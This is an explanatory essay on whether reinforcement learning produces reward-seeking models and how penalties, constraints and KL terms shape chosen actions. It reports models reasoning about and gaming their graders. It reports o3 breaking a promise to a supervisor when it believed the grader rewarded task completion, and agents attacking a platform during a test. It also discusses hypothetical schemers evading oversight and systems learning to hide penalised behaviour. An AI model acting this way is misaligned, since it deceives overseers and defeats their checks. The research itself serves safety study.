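In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that policy-gradient methods will probably not produce systems whose main goal is reward. He defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, a trainer might press a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. If the robot were a reward optimiser, it would press the button itself and leave the rubbish where it was.

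Turner argues that when the trainer presses the button, the update strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it". The update can't strengthen a computation about the button if none contributed to the action. The robot may later learn that the button exists and what it does, but knowing this does not give it a reason to press the button.

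Turner disputes the usual reply that training should produce systems that seek reward because it selects for high reward. He argues that training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. In the mazes with red doors, for example, it selects for reaching red things as well as for reaching doors. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people do not make that their aim.

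Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but Turner objects that their conditions fail in practice. The guarantee for Q-learning, for example, requires the system to try every action in every state repeatedly, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. He also expects a capable system that already cares about tidying to avoid the button, because it could foresee that pressing it would change what it cares about.

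How far this argument applies depends on the type of system. Turner limits the essay to model-free policy gradients. MuZero, by contrast, adds up predicted rewards during its search, so it does choose moves by predicted reward, within the limits of its model and search.

The comparison with evolution shows that selecting for something does not guarantee a system that pursues it, but not that such a system is unlikely. The mechanical argument also assumes that computations about reward are missing or rare when training begins. That is plausible for a robot that starts with random weights, but a language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning starts. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed that case. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that one model already reasoned explicitly about reward when it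 entered alignment training, the stage meant to make it behave as its developers intend. Once such reasoning contributes to successful answers, the policy gradient can strengthen it like any other computation.

The variety of training tasks also affects what a network learns. In a single maze, the rule "go to the red object" can be enough to earn reward. There may be no such shortcut across thousands of mazes, programming problems and essays, but anticipating the grader helps with all of them. Turner acknowledges that a broad range of tasks could therefore strengthen computations about reward, but he replies that training selects just as strongly for the rewarded activities.

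### Different motives behind the same behaviour

Turner's definition concerns what a system chooses, and a system can meet it without running any internal search, whereas Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimiser by its internal search. A network can fit one description without the other. For example, it might please graders out of fixed habit without doing any search, or it might search internally for a route to red doors without having a concept of reward.

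Hubinger and colleagues were especially concerned about a mesa-optimiser that understands it is in training and has a goal that differs from the training objective. It could still behave exactly as the trainers want, because bad behaviour would lead them to change its weights and therefore its goal. The researchers called this deceptive alignment. Such a system would earn full reward in training but might act very differently once it no longer expected correction.

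In 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which compares the motives that training could favour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of its authors, explains how it works. The model considers "cognitive patterns", meaning computations inside an AI that influence its actions, and asks which of them lead to behaviour that causes training to keep them. It gives three prominent answers:

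- Fitness-seekers aim at reward, or at having influence after training, for its own sake.
- Schemers aim at having influence after training because they can use it to pursue some other long-term goal.
- Kludges are bundles of narrower aims that happened to pay off in training, such as making tests pass or telling users what they want to hear.

All three could lead a model to cheat on a programming task by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The reward would be the same in each case, so it could not favour one motive over another. The models' behaviour would differ after training. A schemer might try to disable oversight once it had the chance. A capable fitness-seeker might find new and harmful ways to get a high reward. A kludge might keep cheating on tests, but it would be less likely to pursue a strategy unlike anything in its training.

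The selection model therefore narrows the possible motives but does not settle which one a system has. Its author also warns that it leaves out what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own aims, which could be the main influence on those aims.

### Early evidence from changed environments

Early experiments showed that a system can earn its reward throughout training and still learn the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case from Langosco and colleagues (2022). An agent in a video game received a reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent could still avoid obstacles, but it ran to the right instead of to the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system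 keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

The same kind of failure can occur without reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues also mention a 2018 study in which a network trained to detect pneumonia had learned to recognise the hospital an X-ray came from instead of relying on signs of the disease.

The coin experiment supports Turner's point that selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the agent had no information about how its trainers assigned rewards, while a language model may have a great deal.

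### Models that reason about their graders

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines part of the training of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This part aimed to improve the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. The study looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the scenario in the task. In one example, the model considered whether hidden tests would detect its workaround for a requirement.

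Metagaming became more common during this training, both in alignment tests and in difficult engineering tasks. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a scenario that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also became more likely to search its working environment for a grader.

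The concept of a grader played a growing part in the model's written reasoning, but this doesn't show that the model was pursuing reward. Misaligned actions stayed about as common as before in many of the tests, and successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training tasks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that they could not determine the reason for a misaligned action from the text. A model may mention a grader but act for some other reason, or respond to a grader without mentioning it.

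The effects of later safety training are harder to interpret. Between the late stage of capabilities training and the released model, metagaming in the log scenario fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for the intended reasons or had learned not to write down its other reasons. In an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use, and they confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model turns they sampled from ChatGPT.

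### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about the grader and measured whether its actions changed, a test that does not depend on what the model writes about its motives. For each comparison, they made two copies of a model and trained each on its own set of about 9,000 invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader favoured double quotation marks in code and users favoured single ones. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents never described an AI acting on the preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate. If each copy tends to write code in the style it believes the grader favours, the grader has more influence on it than users do.

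The test requires the two parties' wishes to conflict. In a preliminary version, the documents described only one party's wishes, and models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers also checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, training one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test identified the right party in most cases, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

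They then applied the test to four versions of o3 saved at different points in its capabilities training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader's influence grew as training went on. The balance between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed much less. The grader's influence clearly grew in two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results were mixed in the other two.

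In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then found that it could complete its task only by using the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
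|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This is stronger evidence than the written reasoning, because the experimenters changed the belief and the behaviour changed with it. The right-hand column comes close to the choice in Turner's definition, since the late version usually gave up on the task when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But the invented documents may also have made the models more honest in general, since both early copies broke their promises less often than the same model did before it learned from the documents. A general effect can't easily explain the difference between the two late copies, but it makes the 9% hard to interpret on its own.

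The results suggest that Turner's mechanical argument gives less reassurance about language models than about his rubbish-collecting robot, but they don't show that reward is a model's main goal in every setting. Højmark and colleagues used programming tasks and versions of o3 without safety training. They also defined reward-seeking broadly, as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect another goal.

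Training that encourages cheating seems to strengthen the effect. Højmark and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions that others had trained to hack their rewards. On a question of programming style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The style had nothing to do with cheating, so the training had apparently taught the models something more general than particular ways to cheat.

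Some evidence also comes from the internal activity of newer models. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found internal signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation therefore helped the model earn reward, whether or not reward was its goal.

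An interest in grading can also shape behaviour outside training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for the evaluation organisation METR. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

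The standard remedy for goal misgeneralisation is to add training situations in which the intended goal and its substitute require different actions. For example, moving the coin around during training makes running to the right a poor strategy. Højmark and colleagues argue that this remedy may fail against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will earn full reward in the new situations too, so the rewards will not lead the algorithm to change it.

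## How do penalties change which action is chosen?

Suppose the courier's owner wants to save the flowers. The owner installs a sensor that detects a robot driving across the bed, and the route program deducts a fixed number of points from any route that would trigger it. Route A crosses the bed and scores 12 before the deduction, while routes B and C go around it and score 10 each. A deduction of less than 2 points doesn't change the robot's choice, and a deduction of exactly 2 makes the three routes tie. With any larger deduction, whether 3 points or 3,000, the robot takes route B or C.

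A fourth route, A2, runs along the far edge of the bed, where the robot still flattens some flowers but the sensor doesn't reach. It takes 9 minutes and scores 11. A deduction of more than 1 point now makes the robot abandon route A, but it switches to A2 instead of B. Raising the deduction doesn't help, because it doesn't apply to A2.

Penalties have this all-or-nothing effect on any program that picks the highest-scoring option. A penalty changes nothing until it exceeds the penalised option's lead over the best unpenalised alternative, and then the program switches to that alternative. Because the alternative is the next best by score, it may closely resemble the behaviour the designer wanted to stop. To move the robot to path B, the owner must deduct more than 2 points from A, more than 1 point from A2, and enough from any other unwanted route that scores above 10. This is easy with four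 routes, but in a search over billions of sequences, nobody has a list of the options that score above the intended one.

### Fixed penalties and limits

A hard constraint acts on a search like an infinitely large penalty. A rule against triggering the sensor doesn't solve the problem of A2, because A2 complies with it. A hard constraint can also leave the program with no permitted action. If the owner forbids every route that touches the bed and a fallen tree blocks both paths, the robot can't deliver the parcel. With a 5-point penalty instead, it would cross the bed.

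Penalties and constraints differ more when the limit applies to an average. Suppose only routes A and B exist, and the owner will accept a crossing on one trip in four. If the robot crosses the bed on a share x of its trips and pays a penalty c for each crossing, its average score is

12x + 10(1 − x) − cx = 10 + (2 − c)x

The best share is 100% when c is below 2 and 0% when c is above 2. When c is exactly 2, every share is equally good. No fixed penalty makes 25% the only best share, even though the solution to the constrained problem is to cross on 25% of the trips, for an average of 10.5 points before any penalty.

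Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a similar result for a nonconvex problem. The task is to minimise cos x, for angles between 0° and 90°, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30°. Replacing the limit with a penalty with coefficient c means minimising cos x + c sin x. For any c below 1 the solution is 90°, which violates the limit, and for any c above 1 it is 0°, which meets the limit but makes cos x larger than it needs to be. In convex problems the right coefficient does recover the constrained answer, but the designer has to know that coefficient, and problems involving neural networks are rarely convex.

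Finding a usable coefficient can also require repeated training. In one example, the designers wanted a network with at least half of its weights set to zero, and they needed seven complete training runs to find a penalty that came close enough. Ramirez and colleagues argue that penalties also make accountability harder. Anyone can check whether a model meets a stated limit, but designers can relax a penalised requirement by lowering its coefficient, which can look like routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit soft preferences, and that a model that meets a limit on its training data may violate it on new data.

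### Adjusting the penalty until the limit holds

A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty coefficient that is adjusted during training. Training raises it while the system breaks the limit and lowers it, to a minimum of zero, while the system is below the limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. In the ordinary policy gradient, constrained reinforcement learning multiplies the advantage for cost by this coefficient and subtracts the result from the advantage for reward.

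For the courier, let the price start at 0 and change after each batch of trips by 1.2 times the difference between the share of crossings and 0.25. If the robot always takes the better route at the current price, the batches go like this:

| Batch | Price of a crossing | Route taken | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | +0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | A | +0.9 |
| 3 | 1.8 | A | +0.9 |
| 4 | 2.7 | B | −0.3 |
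| 5 | 2.4 | B | −0.3 |
| 6 | 2.1 | B | −0.3 |
| 7 | 1.8 | A | +0.9 |

From the third batch on, the robot repeats a four-batch pattern, crossing the bed on every trip in one batch and on none in the next three, so it meets the limit only on average. A neural network's policy changes more gradually, but *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports that multipliers overshoot and oscillate in practice too, so systems break their limits during training. The ordinary rule for updating a multiplier responds only to the total of past violations. The paper's method, borrowed from industrial control, also responds to the size of the current violation and to how fast it is changing.

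Even a steady multiplier leaves open what the average conceals. *Saute RL* (2022) compared safety costs on a simulated driving task:

| Method | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| No safety limit | 19.9 | 68 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 16.7 | 64 |
| Stooke and colleagues' multiplier | 13.7 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 |

The improved multiplier had a lower average cost than the ordinary one but a higher maximum cost. Sauté adds the remaining safety budget to the state, so the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out. Sauté's task score was 2.81, slightly below the 2.91 for both multipliers.

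*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single multiplier is fundamentally unsuited to a limit that must hold in every state, because it weights violations equally in all of them. The alternative is to learn a separate multiplier for each state. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a study of motion planning for self-driving cars, the ideal multiplier is zero where the car is safe, finite on the boundary of the safe region, and infinite where no action can keep the car safe.

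### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers also adjust rewards to speed up learning, in which case they usually want the best policy to stay the same. A courier robot rewarded only on delivery may wander for a long time before it finds the house, so a designer might also reward progress along the way. Suppose the courier loses 1 point per minute as before but gains 3 extra points for every minute spent driving towards the house. It can then earn 1 point by driving towards the house for a minute and back for a minute, and it can repeat this for ever without delivering anything.

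*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from s to s′:

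F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Any reward of this form leaves the set of best policies unchanged. This is easiest to see without discounting, where each intermediate potential along a route is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. If the end state has a potential of zero, the total reward for every route from the depot changes by the same amount, −Φ(depot), and their ranking stays the same. With a potential that rises by 3 for each minute nearer the house, the courier gains 3 points for driving forwards and loses 3 for driving back, so the two-minute loop leaves it 2 points worse off.

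Klassen's version of the proof starts from Bellman's recursion. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides gives the recursion for the modified problem, so the value of every action available in a state falls by the same Φ(s). Near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal too.

The theorem also has a converse. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless, but any other kind of change makes a worse policy look best in at least one environment. A designer who knows more about the particular environment may still be able to use such a change safely.

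For the same reason, a potential-based reward cannot keep the courier off the flowers. Suppose the owner gives the flower bed a potential of −5 and everywhere else a potential of 0. The courier loses 5 points when it enters the bed and gets them back when it leaves, so route A still scores highest. To change the best route, a penalty must add up to different totals on different routes.

A potential can give the learner a head start. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial action values come from the potential. The ideal potential is the true value of each state, but knowing those values would mean the problem was already solved, so designers use estimates. Ng and colleagues ran one test on a grid where moves succeeded about 80% of the time. They divided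 the distance to the goal by 0.8 to get roughly the expected number of steps left, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, they often add a penalty that concerns no particular behaviour. It grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the reference model, the version that existed before this training. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, list its purposes, which include keeping the model's language from drifting and preventing it from forgetting earlier skills. The objective is to choose probabilities π to maximise

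Σ π(a) × score(a) − β × KL(π, p)

where p(a) is the reference model's probability for option a, β sets the weight of the penalty, and the divergence KL(π, p) is the sum of π(a) log(π(a)/p(a)) over all options. In training, the reward takes the place of the score.

The solution has an exact formula:

π*(a) = p(a) × exp(score(a)/β) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of p(a) × exp(score(a)/β) over all options, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) takes only a few lines. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

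score(a) = β log(π*(a)/p(a)) + β log Z

Substituting this for the score in the objective cancels the terms in p and leaves

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first part does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so only π* maximises the objective.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the rewards as evidence. If the reference model gives every option the same probability, the formula reduces to the softmax with temperature β. AlphaZero's search also trades value against a divergence, but it measures the divergence in the opposite direction, so its solution has a different form.

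Suppose the courier's reference policy takes A and A2 with probability 10% each, B with 60% and C with 20%. The owner deducts 20 points from route A, leaving it with −8. At β = 1, dividing every weight by exp(10/β) to simplify the arithmetic gives 0.1 × e¹ = 0.272 for A2, 0.6 for B, 0.2 for C and almost nothing for A. These add up to 1.072, so the probability of A2 is 0.272 ÷ 1.072, or about 25%.

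| | Route A | Route A2 | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| β = 5 | 0.3% | 13.2% | 64.9% | 21.6% |
| β = 1 | below 0.1% | 25.4% | 56.0% | 18.7% |
| β = 0.25 | below 0.1% | 87.2% | 9.6% | 3.2% |

With a strong KL penalty, the robot mostly keeps to path B because it already favoured that path. With a weak penalty, it mostly takes A2, the route that the sensor misses. A2 becomes more likely than B once the penalty weight β falls below about 0.56.

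Under this formula, the deduction divides A's share among the other three routes in proportion to the shares they already had, rather than giving it all to the runner-up. Without the deduction, at β = 1, the shares would have been 40.8% for A, 15.0% for A2, 33.1% for B and 11.0% for C, so most of A's share goes to B. The reference policy therefore partly protects the owner from an alternative that nobody thought of, provided the policy rarely took that alternative before.

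Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) point out in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that such a penalty leaves every option with some probability. Route A keeps about one chance in 700 million at β = 1. The exception is an option that the reference model never chooses, which stays at zero however well it scores. Route B remains three times as likely as Route C throughout, because their scores are equal.

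The formula describes an ideal that training only approaches. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) notes that developers do not always include an explicit KL penalty. It still considers the formula a reasonable description, because training starts from the reference model and usually stops long before the trained model has moved as far from that starting point as it could.

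Where developers do include the penalty, the code may not optimise the intended objective. Training programs cannot compute the divergence over all possible answers, so they estimate it from answers the model has just written. Shah and colleagues show that a correct estimate can still produce wrong updates. The simplest estimate works as intended when the program subtracts it from the reward. If the program instead puts it directly into the loss function, its effect on the weight updates averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without moving the model towards the reference model, whatever the value of β. In tests on mathematics problems with four values of β, putting the estimate in the loss made training unstable at two values for one model and three for another.

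The usual version of GRPO puts a different estimate into the loss. It trained stably, but its updates are biased, so it does not optimise the stated objective either. The version with unbiased updates produced better models in mathematics and in science questions outside the training data.

### Paying for shorter answers

Length penalties for reasoning models show how these thresholds work in practice. Models that write out their reasoning tend to write more than they need, which wastes time and money. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a simple remedy in which a correct answer earns a reward of 1 minus a small amount per token and a wrong answer earns nothing. According to the paper, naively mixing length and correctness in this way often makes a model less accurate.

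*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes training a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of 0.005 per token, whether or not the answer was correct. The penalty for 200 tokens therefore equalled the reward for a correct answer. After 50 steps, the model's average answer on a test of school mathematics had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. On these test results, the average reward after penalties rose from 0.147 (0.539 − 0.392) to 0.209 (0.356 − 0.147), because the penalty fell by more than the reward for correct answers did.

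A penalty's weight, or multiplier, can be adjusted during training instead of fixed in advance. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this to keep the average length of an answer within a budget. Its first version penalised every token, and answers became extremely short, because a positive weight always favours a shorter answer. The next version penalised only the excess over the budget, as a fraction of the budget. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens has an excess of 1, so its reward is 1 minus the weight. At a weight of 1.5 its reward would be −0.5, less than the 0 for a short wrong answer. *LACONIC* therefore caps the weight low enough that a correct answer never ranks below a wrong one.

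With this budget, the average length across four mathematics tests fell from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. The budget applied to the average in training, so the average on a new test could exceed it. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, answers still averaged 3,976 tokens. *Leash* (2025) also limits only the average, explaining that a limit on every possible response is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) instead sets a threshold for performance and shortens answers as far as it can while staying above it.

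A strict length limit is simpler, but it can leave the model unable to learn from many questions. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, gave zero reward to any response that exceeded a limit. Early in training, all 16 sampled answers to about half of the questions earned zero, mostly because they were too long. Since GRPO compares answers within a group, the model learned nothing from those questions, and training favoured easy questions that the model could already answer briefly. Later, all 16 answers were correct for about 40% of the questions, and response length settled at around 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000.

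The researchers kept the same limit but discarded questions whose answers all earned the same reward, and they made two other changes to the training algorithm. The model's answers became over 70% shorter with no loss of accuracy. The researchers concluded that the algorithm mattered more than the design of the penalty.

The choice of action also depends on how the reward ranks different failures. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a correct answer 1, a wrong one 0 and an overlong one −1, before a further adjustment for length. Suppose a model is halfway through a hard problem. It can guess now, almost certainly wrongly, for an average reward of about 0. Or it can continue, with a probability q of solving the problem in time and otherwise running over the limit, for an average of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. Continuing has the higher average reward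 only if q is above 50%, so the model is better off guessing even on a problem it would solve 40% of the time by continuing. If overlong answers received 0 instead, continuing would be better at any q above zero.

Other methods try to penalise only unnecessary length. *Adaptive Length Penalty*, one of the approaches in the survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025), penalises length more on questions that the model usually gets right and less on those it usually gets wrong. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) distributes the penalty over the steps of an answer, with the largest penalties on the steps that do least to raise the model's probability of the correct answer. Reasoning became 64.3% shorter on average while accuracy rose by 5.7%, so a penalty need not reduce accuracy if it is applied to the right tokens.

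### Multiplying instead of subtracting

A deduction can always lose out to a large enough gain elsewhere. Multiplying the score by zero avoids this. NAVSIM, a benchmark for self-driving systems that Dauner and colleagues introduced in 2024, scores a planned trajectory in its original version as

score = collision factor × road factor × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

All the terms lie between 0 and 1. The road factor is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. The collision factor is 0 if the car causes a collision, or 0.5 if it hits only a stationary object.

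A fast, smooth trajectory that cuts across a pavement scores 0 × 1 = 0. A cautious one with a progress of 0.4 and full marks for the rest scores 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. Hitting a stationary object multiplies the score by 0.5, so that trajectory scores at most 0.5, while waiting safely with no progress scores 7 ÷ 12, or 0.58. A planner that maximised this score would therefore wait. Zero is the lowest possible score, so if every available trajectory leads to a collision the car would cause, the score doesn't distinguish a scrape from a serious crash.

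### Penalising side effects that nobody listed

All these penalties require designers to name what they want to avoid. The courier's owner thought of flowers, but not of the hedge or the neighbour's cat. Side-effect penalties instead apply when a system changes its surroundings more than its task requires, so they need a general measure of change.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty called relative reachability in 2018. It measures how many situations the system has made harder or impossible to reach, compared with a baseline. Suppose the robot can be at the depot, the gate or the house, and the flowers can be intact or crushed, which makes six situations. All six are reachable before the trip, but the three with intact flowers become unreachable once the robot crosses the bed. The penalty is therefore 0.5 (3 ÷ 6) multiplied by a chosen weight. Route B incurs no penalty, because the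 robot can always drive back. If the penalty applies once per trip, a weight above 4 makes it larger than route A's two-point lead. The same weight also rules out A2, although no sensor covers it, as long as the robot's model of the garden represents the flowers at the edge.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in 2019, gives the system a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. It penalises any action that changes how much of these rewards the system could obtain, compared with doing nothing. Unlike relative reachability, which penalises only losses, it also penalises gains, so it discourages the system from acquiring more power over its surroundings than the task needs.

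Both methods depend on the choice of baseline, and each obvious choice has a flaw. If the baseline is the starting state, the system is also penalised for changes that other people make. The courier would then have a reason to stop the gardener from picking flowers. The designer can instead compare the present with what would have happened if the system had done nothing from the start. This removes the reason to interfere, but it can encourage the system to undo its own good work. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a robot is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the robot, so after it is rewarded, the robot can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

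A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the system has already done. Each effect counts only once, when the system causes it, so the robot gains nothing by returning the vase. But the robot also loses a reason to undo real harm. If opening a gate might let a dog escape, the courier receives the penalty when it opens the gate, and closing the gate afterwards does not reduce that penalty.

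### Penalties in search and in training

A penalty in a search takes effect at the next decision. If the courier robot's program deducts 20 points from route A in the morning, the robot avoids that route the same morning, even if it has never tried another. If the owner removes the deduction in the afternoon, the robot takes route A across the bed again.

A penalty in training can act only on behaviour that the policy produces and the grader detects. Suppose the courier is a trained network that takes route A on 97% of trips and each of the other three routes on 1%. The owner deducts 20 points per crossing and trains the network with groups of ten trips. There is a 74% chance that all ten trips in a group take route A and cross the bed. In that case they all earn −8, so every advantage is zero and the group does not change the network.

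If one of the ten trips takes A2, the group average is −6.1 and that trip has an advantage of +17.1, before any scaling. If that trip takes path B instead, its advantage is +16.2. The one-point difference between the routes matters much less than which one the robot happened to try. Training may therefore move first to whichever unpenalised option the robot tries, whereas a search moves to the best remaining option.

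Imperfect detection also weakens the penalty. If the grader notices one crossing in five, a 5-point deduction lowers the robot's score by only 1 point on average. Route A leads route B by two points before any deduction, so the deduction has to exceed 10 points for B to score higher on average. If the grader never notices the crossing, as on A2, no deduction is large enough.

Training also has the advantage that its effects can spread through the shared weights. If the network learns to avoid flowers, discouraging A may also make it less likely to take A2. But it may equally learn to avoid only the part of the bed that the sensor covers, which earns the same score from the grader. Penalising the visible signs of a behaviour can therefore teach a system to hide the behaviour rather than stop it.

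## What happens when several solutions score equally well?

Suppose the courier's owner forbids every route that touches the flower bed. Paths B and C remain, with 10 points each, so the rule "take the highest-scoring route" no longer determines which one the robot takes, and the choice depends on another part of the program. If the program goes through its list in order and changes its choice only when it finds a higher score, the robot takes B every day because B comes first. If the owner swaps the two entries, the robot takes C every day. A softmax would send the robot along each path on half of its trips.

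Learned scores rarely tie exactly, even when two options are equally good under the true objective. If a value function estimates 10.01 for B and 9.99 for C, argmax selects B every time, though the difference may be only estimation error.

### Ties in a Go program's search

Ties can arise in Go when a program is far ahead. AlphaZero's value function predicts the result but not the margin, so a win by half a point gets the same value as a win by 30, and several moves may have average values close to +1. When the averages are equal, only the bonus in the selection score differs between moves, and the search divides its visits in proportion to the policy's probabilities. If the policy gives three winning moves 60%, 30% and 10%, a search with 800 simulations visits them about 480, 240 and 80 times, and AlphaZero plays the first. Training on these visit shares does not change the policy's preferences.

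The chosen move may give away points that the program does not need in order to win. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, often did this in games it was already winning. It chose moves to maximise its chance of winning rather than its lead, so giving up these points was not necessarily a mistake.

KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019, searches with a different objective, the value of winning plus a smaller term that rises with the expected margin. On AlphaZero's scale, a 99% chance of winning is worth 0.98. If two moves both offer that chance, and the score term adds 0.08 for one and 0.03 for the other, KataGo chooses the first. The term can also outweigh a small difference in the chance of winning. If the first move had only a 98% chance, worth 0.96, KataGo would still choose it, because its total would be 1.04 and the other's 1.01. The term levels off for unusually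 large margins, which limits how much risk KataGo takes for extra points.

### The best policy keeps the reference model's ratio

Ties are normal in training with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check sets the reward. Typically a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, so two quite different but correct proofs of the same theorem get the same reward.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analyse what the KL penalty does to such ties. The formula for the best policy under the penalty implies that

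log(π\*(B)/π\*(C)) = log(p(B)/p(C)) + (reward(B) − reward(C)) ÷ β

When the rewards are equal, the last term disappears, which is why the courier's path B stayed three times as likely as path C at every penalty weight β. A designer therefore cannot make path C more likely relative to path B by weakening the penalty.

Small differences in reward have a large effect when β is small. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally probable under the reference model. If path C earned the courier 0.5 points more than path B, the best policy would make the two equally likely at β = 0.46, favouring B at higher values of β and C at lower ones.

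The researchers also tested what happens in practice by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to output either 1 or 2, with equal rewards for both. They repeated this with several values of β and different random seeds. With ordinary training, all but one run ended with a model that gave only one of the two answers, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. The formula can't explain this result, because the best policy has the same ratio of 1s to 2s in every run, so it would not give only 1s in most runs and only 2s in others.

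### Training favours whichever solution is ahead

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study how the policy changes along the way. They treat each possible outcome as an option with its own adjustable number in a softmax, and assume that training proceeds in tiny steps without sampling noise. The ratio between two options then changes at this rate:

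rate of change of log(p(B)/p(C)) = p(B) × A(B) − p(C) × A(C)

A is the advantage. The probabilities appear in the equation because the policy is trained only on the actions it tries. If actions B and C have the same advantage but the policy takes B three times as often, B receives three times as many updates.

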